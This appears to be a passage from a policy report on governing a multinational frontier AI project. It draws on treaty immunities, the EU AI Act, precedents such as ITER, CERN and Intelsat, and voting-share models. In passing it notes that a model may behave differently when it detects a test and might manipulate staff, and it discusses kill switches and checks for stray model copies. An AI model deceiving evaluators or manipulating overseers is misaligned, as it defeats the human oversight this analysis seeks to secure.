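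### The immunities of international organisations

Governments usually give an international organisation immunity so that no single member can control it through its own courts or police. The founding treaty, or an agreement with the host state, may protect the organisation's buildings and records from searches and its assets from seizure. Immunity does not normally exempt the organisation from the host's law, but local courts and regulators cannot enforce that law against it unless it gives up its immunity.

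Immunity can protect a treaty organisation from national courts, as it did for the European Patent Organisation, which has an office in the Netherlands. In 2015 a Dutch appeals court ordered the organisation to stop blocking emails from trade unions and to let them take part in collective bargaining. The Dutch Supreme Court overturned the order in 2017 because of the organisation's immunity. An AI safety regulator that wanted to inspect a treaty organisation's models could face the same obstacle.

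In the United States, a 1945 statute gives international organisations designated by the president the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments. The president can also limit or withdraw that immunity. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that these organisations have no more protection than foreign governments do today, so people can sue them over some commercial activities. An AI organisation that sold access to its models could therefore be sued in American courts, unless its treaty gave it wider immunity.

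The AI Act exempts international organisations only when they use AI for law enforcement or judicial cooperation with the EU or its members under an international agreement, which implies that it otherwise covers them. The Act's definition of a provider also includes public authorities and other bodies. A treaty organisation could therefore have duties under the Act that the AI Office could not enforce because of the organisation's immunity. If the EU had not joined the treaty, the Commission might argue that immunity granted by Germany and the Netherlands did not bind the EU. It is unclear whether a court would accept this.

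Contractors do not normally share the treaty organisation's immunity, but the Act's main duties might not fall on them. Under the Act, a body that has a model developed and places it on the market under its own name is the provider. If the treaty organisation did this, the main duties would fall on the organisation, which has immunity, rather than the company that built the model.

### Could Germany and the Netherlands join a treaty with weaker rules?

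EU law limits what Germany and the Netherlands could agree to as founders of Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI". Only the EU may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules or alter their scope, unless it authorises its members to act. The AI Act sets common rules for frontier models, so a treaty on the same subject could easily fall within the EU's exclusive powers. In 2024 the EU signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and its member states did not sign separately.

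Germany and the Netherlands have both lost cases of this kind before. In the 1990s they made aviation agreements with the United States that partly covered subjects the EU already regulated, such as certain air fares. The Court of Justice ruled against Germany in 2002 and against the Netherlands in 2007. The rulings did not cancel the agreements under international law, so each country had one set of obligations to the United States and another to the EU. The EU later negotiated its own aviation agreement with the United States.

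A treaty with weaker safety rules than the AI Act could still be compatible with EU law. If the treaty set only a minimum standard, the project could also comply with the Act wherever it applied. The treaty would conflict with EU law if it exempted the project from the Act or required members to let the project sell models that met only the treaty's standard.

Stricter terms could also create legal problems. Forethought's draft would have its members stop frontier training outside the project, but the AI Act is meant to prevent EU member states from restricting AI development unless the Act allows it. A German ban on private training runs could conflict with EU law even if its purpose was safety.

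Germany and the Netherlands might reply that national security is their own responsibility. This would be a good argument for a small military programme that their defence ministries ran with American agencies, but a poor one for a project meant to do nearly all economically useful work, especially if the treaty imposed duties on private companies. Vogiatzoglou explains that EU law can still apply in that situation.

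The partners could avoid these problems by letting the EU join or asking it to authorise its members to take part. They could also add a clause giving EU law priority for EU members. Any option would take time and give the EU a say in the treaty's safety rules. Germany and the Netherlands could join a treaty with weaker general rules, but probably not one that set the AI Act aside for a largely civilian project, unless the EU changed its law first.

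### Four cases

The legal position varies greatly between the kinds of project that governments might set up.

| Project | EU AI Act | American state laws on frontier AI | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted company selling in Europe | Applies to the models it sells | Apply if it meets their conditions | Stronger models kept in-house |
| Classified US government project | Does not apply while all use is military or for national security | Cannot bind federal agencies; may partly bind contractors | How much of a contractor's work counts as federal |
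| Treaty organisation with data centres in several countries | May apply to civilian use in the EU, but may be unenforceable | May be unenforceable | The immunities in its treaty and host agreements |
| Civilian laboratory in the EU | Applies once it goes beyond pure research | Do not apply without a connection to the state | When research becomes product development |

**A contracted company selling in Europe.** Suppose the partners pay an American company to develop a frontier model, and the company sells it to European customers under its own name. The company has to comply with Article 55 despite the government funding. If it also has a more capable model that only its own staff use, the AI Office has to rely on the disputed argument about internal deployment to regulate that model. An internal version trained further from the same base as the commercial model would be easier to regulate,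 because the Commission traces a model's life back to its initial training.

**A classified US government project.** If federal employees trained a model on federal premises and only the armed forces and intelligence agencies used it, neither the AI Act nor the state laws could regulate the project. No federal statute on frontier AI would apply either, so the project's safety rules would come mainly from presidential orders, agency policies and contracts. Allied governments that wanted stricter rules would have to negotiate for them before contributing money or chips. If the US government later sold a civilian version in Europe, the AI Office could ask how the developers had assessed risks during the original training, though much of the answer might be classified.

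**A treaty organisation with data centres in several countries.** If Forethought's organisation trained a model in a Dutch data centre, that would not by itself bring the model under Article 55. But if German tax officials used the model in their ordinary work, the organisation would be supplying an AI system for civilian use in the EU, and the exemptions for research and national security would not apply. The AI Office would then have a good argument that the Act applied, though perhaps no way to enforce the Act. The founders could avoid this problem by agreeing in the treaty to follow a host state's safety law, as the members of the ITER fusion project did with French law.

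**A civilian laboratory in the EU.** The closest real example is the non-profit European Future AI Initiative. An ordinary civilian laboratory would have no treaty immunity and could not claim a military exemption. It could rely on the research exemption while it built experimental models solely for science. Non-profit status alone would not exempt it, since EU product guidance treats non-profit bodies as commercial if they operate in a business context. If the lab published a frontier model for anyone to download, Article 55 would apply, because the Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. If a private partner, such as Schwarz Digits or AMD, built the model into a commercial product, the lab could no longer claim that the model was solely for research.

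## How earlier joint projects chose their safety rules

Governments have chosen safety rules for joint projects in different ways. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has to obey French nuclear law. On the International Space Station, NASA sets overall requirements and each partner writes detailed rules for its own modules. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, writes its own rules. Under AUKUS, a defence partnership, the United States and Britain are sharing submarine reactor technology with Australia, which has created its own regulator.

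| Project | Who writes the safety rules | Who can stop work | Has anyone done so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | France | The French nuclear regulator | Yes, in 2022 |
| Space Station | NASA overall, each partner for its own modules | NASA in an emergency; each partner can hold back its own modules | NASA halted construction in 2003 by grounding its shuttles |
| CERN | CERN, with French and Swiss monitoring of radiation safety | CERN's management | Yes, after an accident in 2008 |
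| AUKUS | Each country for its own submarines | In Australia, the new regulator | Too early to tell |

### ITER and French nuclear law

Seven parties signed the ITER Agreement in November 2006: China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) includes the agreement's full text. Article 14 requires the organisation to observe the host state's "applicable national laws and regulations" on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and several related subjects. ITER has the usual immunities of an international organisation but must still comply with these laws.

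The other members would find it hard to exempt ITER from French law by a vote. Their votes on ITER's governing council reflect their financial contributions, but any decision on Article 14 also needs Euratom's consent. To change the article itself, the council would have to recommend the change unanimously and all seven parties would have to ratify it. Members also had to stay for at least ten years, so none could threaten to leave early over a dispute with the regulator.

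France authorised the ITER reactor by decree in 2012. A year later its nuclear safety regulator, ASN, attached "hold points" to key stages of construction. At each hold point, ITER must show that what it has built and what it plans to build next are safe, and ASN must agree before work continues.

In February 2021 ITER asked for permission to start assembling the tokamak, the ring-shaped machine in which fusion will take place. ASN had a year to decide. It refused on 25 January 2022, a week before the deadline. The letter, ASN's *Demande d’engagement de l’assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l’intérieur du cryostat* (2022), gave detailed reasons, including these:

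- ITER expected the reactor to produce more neutron radiation over its life than the design limit allowed.
- ITER's radiation maps did not show that it could control people's exposure.
- ITER had not finished designing the shielding, whose weight affects the structure supporting the tokamak.
- ITER's model of the building left out recent design changes and known defects, such as places where the concrete base had come away from its earthquake bearings.
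- The first two sectors of the vacuum vessel, the metal chamber that will contain the hot fuel, had the wrong dimensions, so the planned welds might not work.

ASN urged ITER not to take any hard-to-reverse action on the faulty sectors and recommended a thorough design review with outside help.

ITER responded calmly in public. In *The next step in ITER licensing*, its head of safety and quality, Perrier (2022), called hold points a customary part of nuclear regulation and described the errors in the sectors as limited. The hold applied to welding the two sectors together, which ITER considered irreversible, and other work continued. ITER still hoped to keep to its schedule, and in May it lowered the first sector into the reactor pit.

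By the end of the year ITER had announced a further delay. The sectors needed repairs, as did the thermal shields around them, where corrosion had damaged the cooling pipes. In its report on 2022, ASN also criticised ITER for a lack of safety culture in handling some manufacturing defects, including those in the sectors. ITER had to lift the first sector back out of the pit. It finished repairing the thermal shields only in July 2026, according to the ITER Organization's *Tokamak assembly* (2026).

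ASN's refusal was not the main cause of the delay. ITER would have had to repair the defects anyway, and the pandemic and design changes also set the project back. But the hold stopped ITER from welding the sectors together before dealing with their faults, which would have been much harder to repair after welding. ITER had just called those faults limited, and it might have gone ahead if the decision had been its own.

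In 2024 ITER proposed to prove the reactor's safety in stages, because it could not yet prove it for the project's whole lifetime. Data from each stage of operation would support the safety case for the next. ASN thought this suited an exploratory project, but warned that ITER might finish one stage and then be unable to show that the next was safe.

The hold point remained in force after ASN became part of a new regulator, ASNR, in 2025. In its report on that year, ASNR noted that ITER still needed authorisation to assemble the vessel and planned to apply again in 2026. ITER can position the sectors before it receives that authorisation. It had installed six of the nine by late July 2026 and expected to place the last in 2027, according to the ITER Organization's *Installation of sixth tokamak sector module demonstrates accelerating progress* (2026).

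The French nuclear regulator, ASNR, has also exempted ITER's vacuum vessel from the regulations for pressurised nuclear equipment. Those regulations derive from conventional reactors, where pressure is the main strain on the structure. ITER asked for the exemption in March 2025 because magnetic forces put far more strain on its vessel than pressure does. ASNR agreed in April 2026, after an expert review and a public consultation.

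ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection* (2026) replaced the old rules with new conditions. ITER has a year to list its vessel's safety requirements and must hire an accredited third party to check the vessel's manufacture and installation. It must also define which weld flaws it will accept and explain, at least a year before the first experiments, how it will monitor the vessel in use. The ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026) confirms that the vessel remains under nuclear safety oversight.

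ITER's members had a financial interest in this decision, and they welcomed the savings in time and money at their June council meeting, according to the ITER Organization. But ASNR gave a physical reason that engineers could check, and it published the conditions. Partners in a shared frontier AI project would need a similar way to replace outdated tests without being too lenient.

### The Space Station and NASA's minimum requirements

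The United States, Canada, Japan, Russia and eleven European countries agreed on the present rules for the Space Station in 1998. Under the treaty, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), each partner keeps jurisdiction over the modules it registers and over its own nationals on board. NASA sets the overall safety requirements, and the other partners develop detailed ones for the modules they provide.

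Under the 1998 *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* between NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), a partner's own safety requirements must "meet or exceed" the overall ones, so they may be stricter than NASA's but not more lenient. Each partner certifies its own modules, and NASA certifies that the whole station is safe, including the modules that others built. The partners take part in one another's safety reviews and must supply the information needed for them.

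The partners try to decide by consensus. If they cannot agree in time on how to run the station, NASA's representative can decide. A partner that objects can ask for formal consultations and refuse to apply the decision to its own modules until the consultations end. ESA has a similar right over design decisions. In an emergency in orbit that leaves no time for consultation, NASA decides, following procedures agreed in advance.

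NASA caused the longest halt in construction without using any of these powers. It grounded its space shuttles after *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. The large remaining parts were designed to travel on the shuttle, so major construction stopped until September 2006, and the European and Japanese laboratories stayed on the ground. NASA was applying its own safety standards to its own vehicle, but all the partners depended on it.

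In 2001, Russia wanted to take a paying visitor, the American businessman Dennis Tito, to the International Space Station. NASA objected that Tito had too little training and would arrive during a busy period of assembly. Russia insisted, and days before the launch the partners granted an exemption that let Tito enter the American modules only with an escort. NASA led the project but could not easily impose its view, because the station relied on Russian Soyuz capsules as lifeboats.

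### CERN's own rules

Like ITER, CERN has immunities, as Forkel-Wirth (2016) explained in a presentation on its radiation safety. Roy (2007), a member of CERN's safety staff, went further in the presentation *Licensing procedure for LHC*, stating that national laws did not apply there. CERN wrote its own safety rules, inspired by European directives or national laws.

The border between France and Switzerland runs through CERN's site, and CERN used to have separate radiation agreements with the two countries. According to CERN's *Tripartite agreement*, this meant that different rules applied on each side of the border, even though the facilities were technically a single unit. CERN and both governments signed a joint agreement in November 2010. Its official text, the *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2010), gives 16 September 2011 as the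 date it took effect.

ASN's *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010) welcomed a formal framework that let the host countries' authorities monitor safety while respecting CERN's status as an international organisation. CERN's *Radiation protection and radiation safety* emphasised that the three parties would for the first time have a single forum for discussion. Both descriptions suggest a more cooperative relationship than the one at ITER, where the regulator must approve each key stage.

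CERN has stopped its own work after an accident. In September 2008, nine days after the first beam circulated in the Large Hadron Collider, a faulty electrical connection caused a large helium leak that damaged dozens of magnets. CERN kept the collider shut for more than a year, then restarted it well below its intended energy. However, the accident had damaged CERN's own equipment, which gave it a strong incentive to be careful.

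A danger to people outside the organisation is a harder test for self-regulation. Before the collider started, some critics feared it would create black holes that could destroy the Earth. CERN asked a small group of physicists, most of them its own, to examine the risk. They found no danger, partly because cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions in nature for billions of years.

Physicists widely accepted this reasoning, but opponents had no effective way to make CERN defend it before an outside regulator. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed a lawsuit against the US government, which had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost and did not control the project. Opponents of a shared frontier AI project might have the same difficulty in a partner country's courts, and the project would have no natural precedent like cosmic rays to cite as evidence of safety.

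### AUKUS and a regulator built in advance

Australia plans to buy three nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and then build a new class with Britain, using American propulsion technology. Reuters' *Australia to create navy nuclear safety watchdog for AUKUS* put the cost of creating a regulator for the submarines at A$558 million. Australia has no nuclear power stations and has never operated a nuclear submarine. In 2024 it agreed to indemnify the other two countries against nuclear risks from the technology, so it has good reason to want its own regulator.

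The Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator began work in November 2025 under a law passed the year before. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it licenses activities related to the submarines and enforces the licences. Those who must comply include the government and its contractors, according to the Australian Department of Finance's *Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator*. Even a classified government AI project could in principle have a regulator of this kind instead of supervising itself.

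The regulator's independence has limits. ARPANSA, the civilian radiation agency in the health portfolio, has transferred its submarine-related licences to the new regulator (ARPANSA 2025). The new regulator reports to the Minister for Defence, who is also responsible for the navy, and is meant to provide independent assurance while supporting Australia's defence interests and the AUKUS partnership (Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator, *Who we are*). These aims could conflict if a safety problem threatened to keep a submarine in port.

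Its first head, Michael Drake, promised "independent, evidence-based regulation" in the Australian Department of Defence's *An AUKUS milestone* (2025). Australia has no nuclear submarines in service, so that promise has not yet been seriously tested.

The United States and Britain will supply the reactors as complete, sealed units. Australian officials can therefore control how the navy operates and maintains a submarine, but they probably have little influence over its reactor's design. An ally that received a finished AI model from a shared project would be in a similar position. It could regulate how its own agencies used the model, but would have to rely on others to develop it safely.

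### Three models and what each depends on

These projects used three basic models: the host state's law, rules set by a lead partner, and rules the organisation wrote for itself. AUKUS is closest to the first, but each country regulates its own submarines instead of one host regulating a shared project.

Applying the host state's law worked for ITER because France already had strict nuclear laws and a regulator with the expertise to apply them. The members also could not move the reactor to a more lenient country once it was partly built. Euratom, which had agreed to host the reactor under French law, was paying about 45 per cent of the construction cost, and this made it the hardest member to outvote.

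The United States would probably be both the host and the largest contributor in an allied AI project. Under the same model, the project's safety rules would then be a few state laws and whatever the president decided. If the partners wanted European rules, they could put the project in Europe, but copying ITER's Article 14 might not be enough, because it covers only "applicable" laws and the AI Act might not apply to a model that the project never sold. The treaty would have to require the Act's duties by name, whether or not the Act covered the project, and let a regulator pause work.

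The Space Station's rules depended on NASA's large contribution and on a shared physical danger. A partner that built an unsafe module would have put its own astronauts at risk along with everyone else's. The "meet or exceed" rule also let cautious partners adopt stricter standards without persuading the rest.

Belfield's US-led partnership could adopt the same rule, with Washington setting a minimum standard. But partners would lose much of the protection they have on the station. ESA can withhold its own module when it opposes a decision, but a trained model has no separate Japanese or Dutch part to withhold. Japan could shut down the data centres on its territory, but a copy of the model could keep running elsewhere. The threat of a shutdown would be much stronger during training, if the project could not quickly replace the lost computing power.

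CERN's hosts could let it largely regulate itself because most of its hazards, such as high voltages and liquid helium, mainly threaten its own staff and equipment. But they wanted a formal role in radiation safety, where an accident could affect the neighbours. Most of the serious risks from frontier AI, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, would fall on people outside the project. Governments that followed CERN's example would therefore let MAGIC or Forethought's organisation write its own office safety rules, but would insist on outside monitoring of the models.

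### Where the comparison with AI fails

Regulators of nuclear projects can draw on decades of research into radiation and its effects. ASN could compare ITER's expected neutron exposure with a design limit and ask whether a concrete base would hold a given weight. AI regulators have no comparable calculation for the chance that people lose control of a model, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. A regulator with the power to stop an AI project would often have to use that power on much weaker evidence.

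ITER is still a useful example of how to regulate something new. Its staged safety case resembles MAGIC's plan to expand slowly from models that researchers have already shown to be safe. ASN's warning would also apply to MAGIC. Partners could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and then find that they could not justify the next training run, which would put them under great pressure to lower the standard of proof.

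These projects are also easier to supervise because they are physical. An inspector can see whether ITER has welded two sectors, and ITER could not quickly duplicate its reactor in another country. A hold point for AI would have to come before a step that developers can take in minutes, such as giving a model to internal staff or connecting it to the internet. Inspectors would need access to the project's computer logs and some way to confirm that no copies of the model were running elsewhere.

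The regulators also had time to do their work. Australia could set up its regulator years before its first submarine was due, even though it was buying the submarines in large part because of military competition with China. ITER's members faced so little commercial rivalry that they agreed to share its results widely, and the organisation now passes knowledge to private fusion companies. ASN refused to let assembly begin in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and ITER was still preparing its new application more than four years later. A frontier AI project that waited that long could fall several generations behind its competitors, so its members would have a much stronger motive to overrule the regulator.

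## Who could raise or lower the project's own standard

If a shared frontier project came under pressure to move faster, its founding treaty would determine whether members could loosen the safety rules. The outcome would depend on how many votes a change needs, who has a veto, how easily a member can leave, and which rule applies by default if members fail to agree on another.

### Underdal's law

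The best-known version of the worry about weak joint standards is the "law of the least ambitious program", which the political scientist Arild Underdal set out in a 1980 book on managing fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. If states can act only when all the important parties agree, and they judge a proposal purely on its merits, they will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

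Hovi and Sprinz write in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* that the law assumes every state concerned must consent, and that each state weighs the consequences rationally and cares only about its own gains. The law also assumes that without an agreement, every state goes back to making its own decisions.

Unanimity is common in practice, even where treaties do not require it. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of international environmental agreements in which unanimity or consensus was the formal rule in 47 per cent of cases but the practice in 79 per cent. The assumption about what happens without an agreement is less reliable, and it matters a great deal for a shared project.

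### Four partners and a default

Suppose four partners rate safety standards from 0 (no rules) to 10 (no training without proof of safety). Their ideal standards are 3, 5, 7 and 8, and each prefers whichever of two standards is closer to its ideal. Any change to the default needs all four votes.

If the default is 2, the partner at 3 will accept only a standard between 2 and 4, because anything else is further from its ideal than the default. The partner at 5 would accept anything up to 8, and the other two would go higher still, but the partner at 3 would block anything above 4, as Underdal's law predicts.

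If the default is 8, the partner at 8 already has the standard it wants and can block any attempt to lower it. With the same partners and voting rule, the standard is at least twice as strict.

| Default | What all four would accept | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A rise to anything below 4 | The partner at 3 |
| 6 | Nothing, so the standard stays at 6 | The partners at 3 and 5 block any rise, and those at 7 and 8 block any cut |
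| 8 | Nothing, so the standard stays at 8 | The partner at 8 |
| 10 | A cut to anything above 6 | The partner at 8 |

The United Nations' sanctions on Iraq followed this pattern. In 1990 any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed them. Once they were in force, any permanent member could keep them in place by vetoing their removal, as Hovi and Sprinz point out. Similarly, when Britain proposed limiting the powers of the EU's Court of Justice in 1996–97, the need for unanimity protected the court.

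Partners who want strict rules should therefore care about the default at least as much as about their votes. The law of a strict host state could provide that default, as French law did for ITER. But the partners also have to negotiate the default. Before anyone signs, the alternative is no project, and the partner at 3 will accept a default of 8 only if it values membership that much. Underdal's law is most likely to hold during this first negotiation.

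Majority voting makes it easier to change the standard in either direction. If three votes out of four were enough, a default of 2 could rise to almost 8, because the partner at 3 could no longer stop it. A default of 8 could also fall to just above 6 over the objection of the partner at 8.

Even under unanimity, whoever sets the order of votes can influence the result. Suppose the default is 2, the partners vote on proposals of 3 and 3.8, and all four prefer either proposal to the default. If they vote on 3.8 first, the partner that favours 3 can safely veto it, because the others will then accept 3 rather than end up with 2. If they vote on 3 first, the stricter partners can veto it, and the partner that favours 3 will then accept 3.8 for the same reason.

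**Side payments.** Suppose each point of distance from its ideal costs a partner €1 billion. With a default of 2, raising the standard to 6 rather than 4 would bring the partners at 7 and 8 two points closer to their ideals, a combined gain of €4 billion. The partner at 5 would be equally happy with either. The partner at 3 would be two points worse off than under the default, so the strict partners could pay it a little over €2 billion to agree to 6 and still be better off.

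Lenient partners can also pay to lower the standard. If the default were 8, a cut to 7 would be worth €3 billion to the other three and cost the partner at 8 only €1 billion. The four partners' combined distance from their ideals is smallest when the standard is between 5 and 7, so payments would tend to move it into that range from above or below.

In the 1980s Britain resisted European limits on pollution from power stations. Other European governments made compensation payments to countries that had sided with Britain, which left it isolated, and it eventually gave way.

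A partner that can leave has power that does not appear in the voting rules. Suppose the default standard is 8, and the partner at 3 could build its own model to its own standard, but would find leaving as bad as accepting a standard two points from its own. It would stay only if the project's standard fell to 5 or below. The partner at 8 could veto that cut, but the project would then lose a member and face a rival model built to a standard of 3. If the partner at 3 found leaving as bad as a six-point gap, it would accept a standard of 8.

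Underdal later added that only indispensable parties have a real veto. If the others could build the model without the partner at 3, they could leave that partner out, and a default of 2 could then rise to almost 8. Even a superpower is not always indispensable. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect even though the United States had rejected it.

### Forethought's voting shares

Forethought's draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" divides the organisation's equity as follows:

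- 52 per cent for the United States
- 15 per cent for the other eight founders together
- 10 per cent for all countries "in good standing", which include countries that stay outside the project but do not train frontier models without its permission
- 23 per cent for sale in stages to other countries and to companies

Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies' shares carry no votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and the project's responsible scaling policy needs a "supermajority of voting share" of unspecified size. If that also means two-thirds, control of the policy depends on whether shares without votes count towards the total, which the draft leaves open.

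The table assumes that the 10 per cent for countries in good standing does carry votes, which the draft leaves unclear.

| Who buys the 23 per cent, and how the total is counted | US share of the total | What the US needs from others | Who could block the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, and their shares still count (total 100) | 52% | 14.7 points | Countries with more than 10.3 points, such as the other founders together |
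| Companies, and their shares do not count (total 77) | 67.5% | Nothing | Nobody |
| Countries (total 100) | 52% | 14.7 points | Countries with more than 33.3 points |

If company shares count toward the vote total, they have the same effect as votes against every proposal. To pass a proposal, the United States would need almost all of the other founders, or most of them plus some of the countries in good standing. If the shares don't count, the United States has 52 of the 77 votes, just over two-thirds, so it could write the scaling policy and later loosen it without its partners' support.

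The draft also lists treaty amendments as major decisions. If the total is 77, the United States could therefore change the treaty itself, including the voting rules.

The same problem could arise on the project's first day. The 23 per cent goes on sale in stages, so nobody would own it at the start. If unsold shares did not count, the United States would have its two-thirds when the members were adopting their first scaling policy.

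However, the American two-thirds disappears once countries have bought more than one of the 23 points, because 52 is exactly two-thirds of 78. If the countries in good standing had no votes, the total would start at 67, and countries would have to buy more than 11 points to end the American two-thirds. Allies that wanted a say over safety could buy those shares early.

Selling all 23 points to countries might not produce stricter rules, because a single investor with 15 points could join the United States to pass a lax policy over the objections of every other founder. In every version of the count, the United States can block a stricter policy because the others together never reach two-thirds.

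### Six founders out of nine

Forethought's summary of the proposal includes a second condition that is not in the draft treaty. A major decision would also need agreement from two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The United States would then have to persuade five other founders, and any four founders could block a decision.

This condition would help the smallest founders most. If the eight allies divided their 15 per cent according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get roughly 0.2 per cent and no seat on the board of governors, which is open only to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. But in a head count of the founders, New Zealand would carry the same weight as the United States.

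Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea are the only founders with nationwide binding rules for frontier developers. Together they would be one short of a blocking group, so the other six could adopt a weaker policy if they also had two-thirds of the votes. But governments do not always vote in line with their domestic laws, and Britain might side with the stricter group, since its prime minister is seeking international rules on independent checks.

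Four reluctant founders could also block an improvement. As in the example with four partners, the condition would protect whatever rule was already in place, so the default would matter again.

The draft requires AI development to follow a scaling policy but leaves open whether development can begin before members agree on one. If it can't, deadlock would delay the project, and cautious founders could hold out for strict terms. If it can, the contractor's own safety framework and the host state's law would govern it, and Washington could avoid a stricter policy by never agreeing to one.

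The default is clearer for deployment, which is a major decision and could not go ahead until enough members agreed. Starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could approve one with its ordinary majority.

### Kill switches and the right to leave

Forethought proposes safeguards in addition to votes. Every founder would have access to the data centres' kill switches. The project would also encrypt its models' weights, if this proved technically feasible, and give each founder part of what was needed to unlock them. Unlocking them would take six founders, so four could keep a stored model locked, though they would have more trouble stopping a copy that was already running.

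Any founder with a working switch could halt a training run it considered unsafe, even if it had lost the vote. But the United States might well refuse this, according to a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal. The footnote suggests that each founder could instead own a fixed share of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. Since half the project's computing would be in the United States, the allies could then slow the project but not stop it.

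The draft has no clause on withdrawal. Most allies would lose their votes and their guaranteed right to buy advanced chips if they left, and if they then trained a frontier model without permission, the members could cut them off from all trade in AI. The United States could continue alone much more easily, because it would have half the data centres on its own soil and probably the main contractor too.

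Allies could also make threats. Forethought's list includes withholding chips and chipmaking machines, closing their markets to American AI, forbidding their citizens to work on American projects, and building a rival system. Forethought accepts that many of these look unlikely today, but argues that countries might act very differently if they expected to lose all power to whoever built AGI first.

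The threat to withhold chips would work best before the data centres were full. Once the United States had enough chips to complete the project, the Netherlands could no longer expect much in return for its chipmaking machines. Allies that want a strict standard therefore have a reason to get it into the treaty before they deliver the hardware.

### How Intelsat's votes changed

The original Intelsat also gave the United States a majority, but it had a better rule for important decisions. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces the 1964 treaty, under which COMSAT, the company that represented the United States, started with 61 per cent of the votes. Britain had 8.4 per cent, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.

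Fourteen kinds of decision needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 more. They included budgets, major contracts and technical standards for ground stations. The United States, as the largest member, could therefore never pass these decisions alone, however large its share became. If Forethought's treaty copied this rule, the United States would need allied support even with 67.5 per cent of the votes.

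To break deadlocks, the negotiators also lowered the required margin to 8.5 on certain matters, such as a contract or a launch, if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so at the original shares the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, notes that Washington had insisted on including those three countries as a counterweight to Europe.

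| Date | US share | Could the US pass important decisions alone? | Could it block them alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 61% of votes | No | Yes |
| Lowest possible share under the 1964 treaty | 50.6% of votes | No | Yes |
| From 1973 | At most 40% of votes | No | No |
| 1996 | 19% of investment | No | No |

The 1964 treaty limited all later members to a combined 17 per cent, so the American share could not fall below 50.6 per cent. The permanent agreement that replaced it in 1973 removed this protection. Its voting article, reproduced in *Article IX* on the website of JAXA, Japan's space agency, barred any board member from casting more than 40 per cent of the votes.

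A substantive decision then needed the support of either at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes between them, or all but three board members, whatever their voting shares. The United States could therefore block a decision only if at least three other board members joined it. By 1996, when Intelsat had 139 member countries, COMSAT's investment share was still the largest but had fallen to 19 per cent, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

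Most of Intelsat's early decisions were unanimous, as Hadshar reports, so members rarely needed the formal rules to settle a dispute. The rules probably still influenced what they agreed to, since everyone knew who would win a vote.

The Europeans accepted American control in 1964 partly because the treaty provided for renegotiation within about five years, when they expected to be stronger. They had considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. Members could leave on three months' notice, but until Ariane first flew in 1979, Europe had no rocket that could put communications satellites into the high orbit they needed.

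Forethought's treaty would also be temporary, with a permanent replacement due five years after the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. For satellites, influence in the second decade was worth waiting for. In an AGI project, however, the most dangerous training runs could take place under the temporary rules, and the country in control might be far stronger by the time its partners could renegotiate. Promises of a larger vote later are therefore worth much less to allies than they were in 1964.

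### A safety board inside the project

Governments could also take some safety decisions away from the members' vote. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a civilian board of technical experts for a project run by the US government alone. The board would decide whether the project could train a model above each new compute threshold and use it internally for particular kinds of research. An act of Congress would make the board's decisions binding.

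The project's researchers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, at four kinds of checkpoint:

1. before the main training run
2. after it, before further training to refine the model
3. before staff use the model for their own work
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

The project would stop by default and could continue only if the researchers convinced a supermajority of the board, so a cautious minority could keep it stopped. The checkpoint before internal use would also cover models that the project never released.

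Any member of staff could start a pause between checkpoints by contacting a designated colleague, who would not interact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would decide when to resume training. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that someone could abuse the power to pause to sabotage the project, but considers requiring senior approval a reasonable protection.

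Two more teams would check the project's work. One would audit its safety methods for weaknesses, and the other would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. The second team would not decide whether to accept the risk, so it should be less likely to adjust its estimates to suit a decision.

American nuclear regulation offers two precedents for the board. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules for civilian power plants. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees nuclear weapons sites and makes recommendations that the Department of Energy must answer but can reject. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers binding powers, but would limit them to technical safety. Elected leaders would still decide how to deal with rival countries during a pause.

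Evidence good enough for the board to judge is hard to find. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to write a convincing safety case for very advanced models before it is possible to train them, and concludes that pauses are likely. Pauses would give a government that had joined the project to stay ahead of China a strong reason to weaken the board.

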